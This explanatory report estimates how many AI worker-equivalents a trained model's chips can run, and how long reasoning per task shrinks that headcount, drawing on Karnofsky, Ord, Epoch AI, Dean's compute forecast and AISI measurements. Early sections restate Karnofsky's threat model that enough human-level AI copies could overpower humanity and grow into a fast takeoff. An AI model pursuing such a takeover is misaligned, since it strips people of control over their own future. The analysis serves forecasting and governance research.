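# How many AI workers a trained model can supply when top performance needs long reasoning

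## What it takes to copy a trained AI worker

The supply of AI labour is the amount of work that trained AI models can do with the computer chips available to run them. Forecasters care about it because software is easy to copy, so a company that has trained a capable model can use it on many tasks at once. Some people therefore expect only months or a few years to pass between roughly human-level AI and something far more powerful. The amount of labour a stock of chips can supply depends on how much computation each task takes. Since late 2024, AI developers have been getting better results by letting models reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation per answer.

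### Training a model and running it

The models are large language models, which consist mostly of a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, govern what a model produces from a given input. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average.

Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a few words of existing text and predicts the next one. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and repeats this across a vast body of text. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests. This stage increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

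Inference is running a model after training has set its parameters. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. Every token requires arithmetic, and the total amount of arithmetic is called "compute". A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many models is only some of them. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI's GPT-5. It guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which gives 100 to 600 billion operations per token. An answer of a thousand tokens, about a page and a half of text, would then take at least 100 trillion operations.

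Copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, about what an ordinary hard disk holds. But to run the model, a company has to load the parameters into the fast memory of specialised chips and keep those chips busy for as long as the task lasts. One group of chips can handle many tasks at once, but each running copy takes up a share of their capacity that nothing else can use in the meantime. Training uses the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went on running models, with training and experiments taking the rest.

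### A cost that customers share and a cost that they don't

A company pays to train a given model once, before the model has any customers, and every later use helps to cover that expense. Inference costs money on every task.

In a hypothetical example, a company spends $100 million once to train a model, but spends another $2 on inference for every task a customer brings.

| Tasks over the model's life | Training cost per task | Inference cost per task | Total per task |
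|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100.00 | $2.00 | $102.00 |
| 100 million | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $2.00 | $2.01 |

The average cost of a task is F/N + c, where F is the training cost, N is the number of tasks and c is the inference cost of one task. More customers raise N, which lowers F/N but doesn't change c.

Suppose the company wants better answers. It could spend ten times as much on training, which at ten billion tasks would raise the training share from one cent to ten cents per task and the total to $2.10. Or it could leave training as it is and have the model write ten times as many tokens on each task. Then c becomes $20 and the total $20.01, and signing up more customers can't bring it below $20. The example slightly understates the cost of the first option, because a company that spends more on training usually builds a larger model, which costs more to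 run per token.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared the two kinds of cost to those of making software and hammers in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A word processor takes a lot of engineering to write, but supplying it to another customer costs almost nothing. A toolmaker also has to design its hammer, but most of the expense is in making each one. Ord thinks heavier use of inference makes AI companies' costs somewhat more like the toolmaker's.

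Both costs are large in practice. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5, a figure that covers much more than the training run. They also estimated that it spent about $4 billion on inference for all its products in the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 that December, so it soon had to pay the "one-off" cost again, and N had only four months to grow.

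Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025. Its compute spending has risen steeply since. Compute was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

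### Models that reason before they answer

Early chatbots wrote each answer from the first word to the last in a single pass, with no chance to plan or revise. A reasoning model writes out its working first. It may try an approach, find a mistake, start again and compare results, and the user usually sees only the finished answer. The tokens of this working are called reasoning tokens, and the chips must compute them just as they compute the tokens of the answer.

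OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces two charts from the announcement. They show o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, in one chart, and with the compute the model uses to work on each problem, in the other.

For 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pre-training to educating an employee before they start work, and inference to the time they then spend on the job. An employer who wants a better report could hire someone with more education, or could give a current employee a hundred or a thousand minutes to write it instead of ten. In terms Ord borrows from psychology, pre-training improves a model's quick intuitive responses ("System 1"), while longer inference gives it room for slow, structured thinking ("System 2").

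The comparison with human employees fails in one respect that matters a great deal for counting workers. Each person has to be educated separately, whereas a model is trained once and all its copies share the result. The work itself still has to be done separately for each task. If a task takes a thousand minutes, a hundred copies doing one such task each need a hundred thousand minutes in total.

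Not every model gives better answers when it is allowed to think longer. Ord points out that a model tends to become incoherent when its reasoning gets ten times longer, unless the developer has used a lot of reinforcement learning to prevent this. Even then, the gains often level off, and further improvement takes more research. A reasoning model therefore costs more to train as well as more to run on each task.

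In return, the extra inference gives users flexibility. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times as much on a difficult mathematics problem as on a simple question. A larger pre-trained model, by contrast, costs more to run on every task, including easy questions.

### Where the extra inference happens

Early in 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord introduced a distinction between inference at deployment and inference during training. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

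Inference at deployment is the extra compute a company uses each time a user gives the model a task. For example, o1 uses this compute when it writes several pages of reasoning before answering a question.

Inference during training is extra compute that a developer uses in-house to produce data or feedback from which a better model can learn. A developer might have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, check them automatically, and add the best to the training data for its next model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3, the successor to o1, partly on output from many runs of o1. Reinforcement learning also uses inference this way, since the model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored.

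The chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether inference happens during training or at deployment, but the costs are spread differently. In the invented example, extra inference at deployment raises the $2 cost of every task, while extra inference during training raises the $100 million cost that customers share. If the next model can then give equally good answers without the long reasoning, which is the aim of distillation, the company has turned a cost per task into a one-off cost. Ord leaves open how far this can go with language models.

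### What counts as a copy

People who say that a company could run "a million copies" of a model can mean very different things.

People who talk about copying an AI worker might mean copying the model file, which stores the model's parameters. A million copies of the file would take up a lot of disk space and do no work by themselves. A shortage of files hardly ever keeps a company from expanding its AI workforce.

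More often they mean running instances. A running instance is one occurrence of the model working on its own task, with its own text and its own share of the chips. This sense of "copy" is the one that matters for estimating labour, and one file can support as many instances as the available chips can run. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's internal users regularly got through more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, so each of them must have had several instances running in parallel.

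The number of hours AI agents run is a poor guide to how much they get done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. That is 24.8 hours of agents running for every eight hours of human work, including agents that other agents had started, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure measures only time, so it does not mean that each human researcher gained the equivalent of three more. Some of those hours may have replaced a week of somebody's effort, and others may have produced nothing usable. OpenAI also found that, among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

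Comparing AI with a workforce requires a unit of work. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI running that does what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. An instance that runs around the clock and takes two hours to do a person's full day of work supplies twelve worker-equivalents. If it takes four instances running all day to do one person's daily work, with some drafting and some checking, the four together supply one worker-equivalent.

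Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens a worker-equivalent, which it calls a "digital worker", needs per day. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second is based on the tokens a model uses to complete tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software problems that take a person an hour, so matching a person for eight hours would take between 800,000 and 8 million. The task-based estimate is 3 to 33 times as high as the first, and the same chips would supply correspondingly fewer worker-equivalents.

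The definition counts worker-equivalents only "on tasks the AI can do". A company whose chips could supply a million worker-equivalents could not replace a million employees, because most jobs include some tasks that the model cannot do, however long it reasons.

### The question

Suppose a company trains a model that can do the work of a good accountant, but only if it reasons at length about each set of books. How many accountants' worth of work can the company's chips supply on the day the model is ready? How much does a day of that work cost compared with an accountant's salary? If it is too expensive for ordinary firms at first, how soon will they be able to afford it, and who gets to use it until then?

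The cost of human-level AI work could be very low or very high. Ord asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine it at 10 cents an hour and then at $10,000 an hour. At 10 cents, companies would immediately try to move all kinds of jobs onto the system. At $10,000, not much might change at first, although a government or a large company could still afford an hour or two.

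## Counting the copies that the training chips could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, even for years. Once training ends, the company could use the same chips to run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many. The number matters to his argument that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

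### Karnofsky's division

Karnofsky adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. He supposed that around 2036 a developer trains a system able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the training budget would cover:

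10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky calls this about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are rough. The running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training cost is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. Changing either by a factor of ten changes the number of copies by the same factor. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give even more copies.

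The division gives total running time, so the number of copies that can work at once depends on how long the training took. If the chips took a year to perform 10³⁰ FLOP, they can run 317 million copies at once. If they took only three months, the developer must have four times as many chips, which can run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A copy that worked at a person's pace without stopping would do more than four years' work in one year, so 300 million "worker-years" is an underestimate in this respect.

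### Why larger models come with more copies

Karnofsky estimates training cost and running cost separately, but for a language model the two are linked, which is why the headcount tends to rise as models grow.

Here N is the number of active parameters (not the number of tasks, as in the earlier cost example) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Generating a token takes about 2N operations. Training takes about 6N operations per token, 2N to make the prediction and 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the training run takes about 6ND. Dividing by 2N gives 3D, so the computation that trained a model could generate about three times as much text as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size.

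A developer with a fixed budget must choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs to find the best balance. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

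Putting D = 20N into the training cost gives the standard result:

- Training: 6N × 20N = 120N² operations
- Generating one token: 2N operations
- Tokens that the training budget could generate: 120N² ÷ 2N = 60N

The computation needed to train a model grows with the square of the model's size, while the computation needed to generate a token grows only in proportion to it. A model ten times as large takes 100 times as much computation to train and ten times as much to generate each token, so the computation used to train it could generate ten times as many tokens. The number of tokens therefore grows with the square root of the training computation.

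Epoch AI's lower estimate for a day's work is 240,000 tokens, or 60 million over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, 60N tokens amount to one worker-year for every million parameters.

| Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens the same compute generates | Worker-years at 240,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.2 trillion | 70,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 60 trillion | 1 million |
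| 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 600 trillion | 10 million |
| 91 trillion | 10³⁰ | 5,500 trillion | 91 million |

The last row uses Karnofsky's training budget and gives a little under a third of his figure of 300 million. That is fairly close, given how little the two calculations have in common.

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the intuition behind the arithmetic in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said a model gets millions of days' worth of experience during training, so it is unsurprising that the same chips can run millions of copies. He guessed, without calculating it, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run perhaps a million copies of it. For an AI able to replace everyone at an AI company, he guessed 100 million copies. Under the square-root rule, that hundredfold increase would take about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

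### How real models depart from the rule

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. For a model with a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 26.5 trillion tokens of training text by one method and 94.1 trillion by another. The compute used for training could then generate 80 trillion tokens in the first case and 280 trillion in the second.

Developers also ignore the rule on purpose, because it gives the best model for a fixed training budget without accounting for the cost of running that model. A company that expects many customers can train a smaller model on much more text and save money on every use. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

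A larger and more recent example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. By the more general formula, 3D, the computation used for training could generate 99 trillion tokens, whereas 60N would give only 2.9 trillion. A conventional model trained with the same computation, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have had about 280 billion parameters, and that computation could have generated only 17 trillion tokens. Choosing a model that needs less computation per token multiplied the potential workforce almost sixfold.

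Long reasoning gives developers another reason to train a smaller model on more text. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, 2026) looked for the best way to use a training budget when the developer knows the model will make repeated attempts at each question. With a fixed amount of inference compute, a smaller model can make more attempts. They found that the best choice was a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained on far more text. Their 106 models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their test tasks were simple, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation.

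The figure of 2N per token has a weakness of its own, and this one makes the headcount too high. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the tokens before it. The longer the text, the more there is to relate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) sets out the full cost. For an answer of T tokens to a short prompt, it comes to about

2NT + LdT²

where L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of the attention calculation in each. Because the second term contains T², doubling the length of an answer more than doubles its cost. In an invented model with 100 billion active parameters, 100 layers and a width of 10,000, attention adds 5% to the arithmetic of a 10,000-token answer. It adds 50% at 100,000 tokens and 500% at a million.

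Developers work hard to shrink this term. At a context length of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as the company's previous model, V3.2. But the simple count still overestimates the number of copies most for models that reason at great length.

### Millions of copies, and how fast they run

The best-known version of the estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As part of his definition of "powerful AI", he wrote that a developer could use its training resources to run "millions of instances" of the model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

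Amodei doesn't show how he reached "millions", except to note that it fits the size of the computing clusters companies were expected to have by about 2027. The speed comes from the AI of the time, which could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. He repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he also asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027.

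A company can't maximize both the number of copies and their speed, because both depend on the same chips. Romeo Dean (2025) examined this trade-off in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He forecast that in the first quarter of 2027 the leading AI company would have computing power equal to 7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It would use 6% of this to run AI researchers, enough for about 300,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model, each producing 230 tokens per second.

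Chips are rarely free just because a training run has ended. Dean expects the company to use 30% of its computing power for training runs, 27% for generating training data, 20% for serving customers, 14% for research experiments and 6% for running AI researchers. If it put everything into AI researchers, it could run about 17 times as many, but it would have to stop training its next model and turn its customers away. It also might not want that many, and Dean keeps their share at 6% throughout 2027 because the company would have plenty of AI researchers and too few chips for their experiments.

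Dividing one FLOP figure by another can also overstate the number of copies, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. They spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Dean assumes that a company gets about 30% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic overall, but only 10% when it serves customers. On those figures, Karnofsky's method would overstate the number of copies about threefold. For the AI researchers, Dean uses how fast the chips can read their memory instead of how much arithmetic they can do.

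He imagines 1,000 specialised chips that a company might build for itself in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 5 terabytes, and each copy needs about 25 gigabytes for a running record of the text it is working on. With some memory set aside for other purposes, one chip has room for 440 copies, which share one set of parameters. To produce the next token for all 440, the chip has to read the parameters and all the records once, which it can do 45 times a second.

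The alternative is to spread one set of parameters over ten chips and let only ten copies use it. Together, ten chips can read their memory ten times as fast as one, and they have far fewer records to read, so each copy runs 30 times faster.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing each set | 440 | 10 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
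| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast arrangement produces about a fifteenth as much text as the slow one. The chips have to read the same amount of parameter data however many copies they run, and the fast arrangement shares that reading among ten copies instead of 440. As a result, the chips read about 530 gigabytes for every token they produce, compared with about 36 in the slow arrangement.

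A moderate increase in speed reduces total output much less. Dean's main forecast of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second uses about 4,000 of these chips, or 17 million tokens per second for every 1,000 chips. That is 87% of the output of the slowest arrangement, with each copy running five times as fast. He didn't fully account for delays in passing data between chips, so the real loss could be larger.

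Dean equates 230 tokens per second with about 20 times the speed of human thought. On that scale, the fast arrangement runs at nearly 120 times human speed, just above the top of Amodei's range. Running millions of copies at 100 times human speed would therefore take many more chips than running the same number at 10 times. A company would probably save the highest speeds for urgent work.

### From a headcount to a fast takeoff

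Karnofsky's argument has three steps. It starts with 300 million copies, and he then describes how that number could grow.

The developer of a human-level AI would gain a large workforce all at once when it finished training the model, whereas an ordinary company needs years to recruit and train a few thousand specialists.

Next, the copies earn money, and their owner uses it to buy or rent more chips. Karnofsky thinks this could bring the AI population into the billions.

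Finally, some of the copies look for ways to run AI more efficiently. Every improvement lets the same chips run more copies, which can then look for further improvements. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that threefold gains are routine at several levels of the software. Three such gains would multiply the number of copies by 27, from his 100 million to 2.7 billion.

The second step takes time because the chips have to be made first. Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow about 2.25-fold a year up to the end of 2027, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and fast memory. By then he expects the leading company to be using 15–20% of the world's AI computing power, so renting all the rest would increase its computing power only five- to sevenfold. The third step can be faster because better software works on existing chips straight away, but developing it requires experiments,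 which Dean expects to be in short supply.

The second step also depends on what each copy costs to run. If an AI worker earns $400 a day and uses $4 of computing, one day's income pays for 100 worker-days of computing, so the workforce can grow as fast as its owner can find chips and customers. If the same worker had to write 100 times as many tokens to do the job, its computing would cost $400 a day, leaving nothing to reinvest.

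### The tokens behind each worker

All of these estimates rely on an assumption that their authors seldom state: a copy gets through its work with a modest number of tokens. The headcount depends directly on that number:

worker-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens needed for a day's work

Dean's 300,000 copies would together produce about 6 trillion tokens a day. If a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, that is 25 million worker-equivalents, or more than 80 per copy. If it takes 8 million tokens, Epoch AI's highest estimate, that is 750,000 worker-equivalents, or 2.5 per copy, so treating each copy as one worker would undercount them in both cases.

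Karnofsky's calculation assumes that human-level thinking takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the system had to do 100 times as much computation to match a person, it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the 300 million years of work would shrink to 3 million. That would still be more than ten times the staff of Intel or Google, but no longer a noticeable share of the world's workers.

Ord made this point about Amodei's "millions" in February 2025. He called the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance, because it determines how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. He wrote that developers who improve a model by using 100 times as much inference on each task can use it on only 1% as many tasks as if they had improved it through pre-training.

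The 1% is a simplification. Suppose two companies start with equivalent models and reach the same higher ability, one by using 100 times more compute for pre-training and the other by using 100 times more for inference on each task. Under the Chinchilla rule, the first company's new model is ten times as large, so each task takes ten times as much compute as before. Each of the second company's tasks takes 100 times as much. If they own equal numbers of chips, the second can handle a tenth as many tasks as the first. But the first company probably needed far more chips for training. If it has 100 times as many as the second, it can handle 1,000 times as many tasks.

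*Scaling inference* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same reasoning to Karnofsky's figure a month before Ord's essay. OpenAI's o3 had just achieved record scores, but it cost around $3,000 per task on one reasoning test. The post argued that if the first human-level systems were that expensive to run, the sudden appearance of hundreds of millions of copies would be much less plausible. It suggested that leading models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, which would reduce Karnofsky's figure to 300,000.

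The writer Gwern disagreed in a reply to the post, arguing that the main purpose of a costly reasoning model is to produce training data for its successor. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to deploy, the developer can keep it in-house and go on training until a better model costs 100 times too much, then ten times, and eventually less than the original. Such a developer would have few AI workers when it first reached human-level performance, but it might be able to run very large numbers of them by the time it released a model to the public.

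## Measuring how much reasoning top performance takes

A model can attempt the same task with ten thousand tokens or ten million, and it often does better with more. The token multiplier, k, is the factor by which tokens per task must rise for a model to reach a higher level of performance. If a model solves 50% of a set of problems using 100,000 tokens on each, and needs a million on each to solve 80%, then k is 10 for that improvement. The value of k differs between models and between kinds of problems.

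### From a curve to a multiplier

To find k, a tester runs one model on one set of tasks at several token budgets. The tester then plots the score against the logarithm of the tokens, so that every tenfold increase takes up the same width on the chart. Through the middle of the range, the points often lie close to a straight line. The slope of the line, b, is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. To gain Δ points, the model needs

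k = 10^(Δ/b)

times as many tokens. With a slope of 30, gaining 15 points takes about 3 times as many tokens, gaining 30 takes 10 times as many, and gaining 60 takes 100 times as many. With a slope of 10, gaining even 30 points takes 1,000 times as many.

The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%, and many curves flatten well below that. On this flat part, called the plateau, extra tokens barely raise the score and the formula stops being useful.

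ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on visual puzzles they haven't seen before, has published figures that show both parts of the curve. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes Claude Opus 4.8's scores on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's oldest set of puzzles, at four settings of reasoning effort. The last column below is the slope between each setting and the one before.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Points per tenfold increase in cost |
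|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | – |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 26 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 9 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | 1 |

Medium effort costs 1.4 times as much as low effort and scores 3.5 points higher. Max effort costs 2.2 times as much as high effort and scores half a point higher, a difference that could be luck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this kind of flattening as typical. Most published results give only one point on the curve. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed that evaluators report the whole curve.

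The tasks have to stay the same across measurements, because a model that writes ten times as many tokens may be doing ten times as much work. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than fixing one bug, but it also takes a person longer. If tokens rise in proportion to human hours, the AI needs no more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. Only extra tokens spent on the same job make an AI worker more expensive relative to a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 came from models doing bigger jobs, although its charts use invented data.

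### The first reasoning models

The best-known estimate of k comes from OpenAI's launch charts for o1. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord read from them that about 100 times more inference raised o1's score from 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase. He found nearly the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He calls the pattern common but not universal, since some models levelled off below 80% and others improved more slowly.

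In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord then asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from the length of its reasoning. He compared Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the popular name for an October 2024 model that wrote short answers, and assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. On MATH level 5, a set of hard mathematics questions, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens and scored 34 points higher.

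Ord divided up those 34 points by plotting Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and following the line back to the length of Sonnet 3.6's answers. At that length, Sonnet 3.7 would have scored 6 points higher than Sonnet 3.6. He attributed those 6 points to reinforcement learning (RL) and the other 28 to longer reasoning.

| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from length |
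|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% is probably too high. Ord notes that Sonnet 3.6 scored so close to zero on the mock exam that a curve would fit better than a straight line, which would raise RL's share of the gain somewhat. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to each cause. But they compared Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off, and even then Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much.

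Separating the two causes is also a little artificial, because RL taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. The distinction hardly matters for counting workers, since a company that wanted Sonnet 3.7's best scores had to pay for the long reasoning regardless of what made it useful.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it more. Ord estimates that matching 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, or about 32 times more inference for every tenfold increase in training. He bases this on Jones (2021), who studied board games, and on Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) at Epoch AI. Both sources predate reasoning models.

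In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. If another tenfold cut in training compute also multiplied the tokens needed by 14, matching a model trained with 100 times more compute would take about 200 times as many tokens. The models also differed in ways other than training compute, so this estimate is rough.

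More inference can make up for less training only until the model's scores plateau. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every half-year period, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget.

Ord argues that more RL is a poor substitute for more inference. In the o1 charts, 100 times more RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from the same increase in inference. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, as the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

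RL was good value while developers spent little on it. But once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will need longer reasoning, which companies pay for on every task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts that mostly don't give compute numbers. RL methods have probably improved since then. In one set of much smaller experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, and a doubling would be enough to close the gap Ord measured. RL can also let models solve some tasks that they couldn't have solved before with any amount of inference.

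But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that these new tasks usually need long outputs, so the first models able to do them will be expensive to run. The two disagree more about how long they will stay expensive, since the cost of any given ability has been falling quickly.

### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the curves for newer models over a much wider range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submitted answers per attempt. When a model's text grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. In half of the attempts, the testing software showed the model whether each answer was right.

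The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the larger one. The last column converts each gain into a slope.

| Tasks | Usual budget | Larger budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
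| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All of these slopes are well below the 30 that Ord found, partly because some of the usual budgets were already large. At these slopes, ten more points would take about 7 times as many tokens on FrontierMath and about 40 times as many on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on TerminalBench was small, but it came from only 1.4 times as many tokens, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. These figures are averages across models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems.

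AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of using more tokens per task in terms of human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. AISI used a success rate of 80% and tested models on hacking exercises. The leading models' time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

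With 20 times as many tokens, the models could do tasks seven times as long. Longer tasks need more tokens anyway, so the increase per hour of human work is about threefold (20 divided by 7). This calculation uses the token limits for each attempt, so the increase in tokens actually used could be smaller or larger.

AISI measured how token use rises with task length by taking the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This number grew in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A ten-hour task would then need 5 to 10 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so the tokens needed per hour of human work would not increase as tasks get longer.

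AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's formula, under which a 40-hour week of work (2,400 minutes) should take at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute of work. The rule of thumb implies something like a million times as many. If it is closer to the truth, long projects will need far more AI computation per hour of human work than short ones.

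### The tasks that reward long reasoning

Long reasoning helps most when a model can check its work and the task has many steps in which it can go wrong and recover. A programming model can run its code, read the error message and try again. In a hacking exercise, the model can tell that it has succeeded when it finds the hidden password. One AISI exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only when AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

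On the medical questions in HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models have no tools and no way to test their advice, and thinking longer won't supply a medical fact they never learned. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that the flat curve could partly reflect their set-up or the small AI model that graded the answers.

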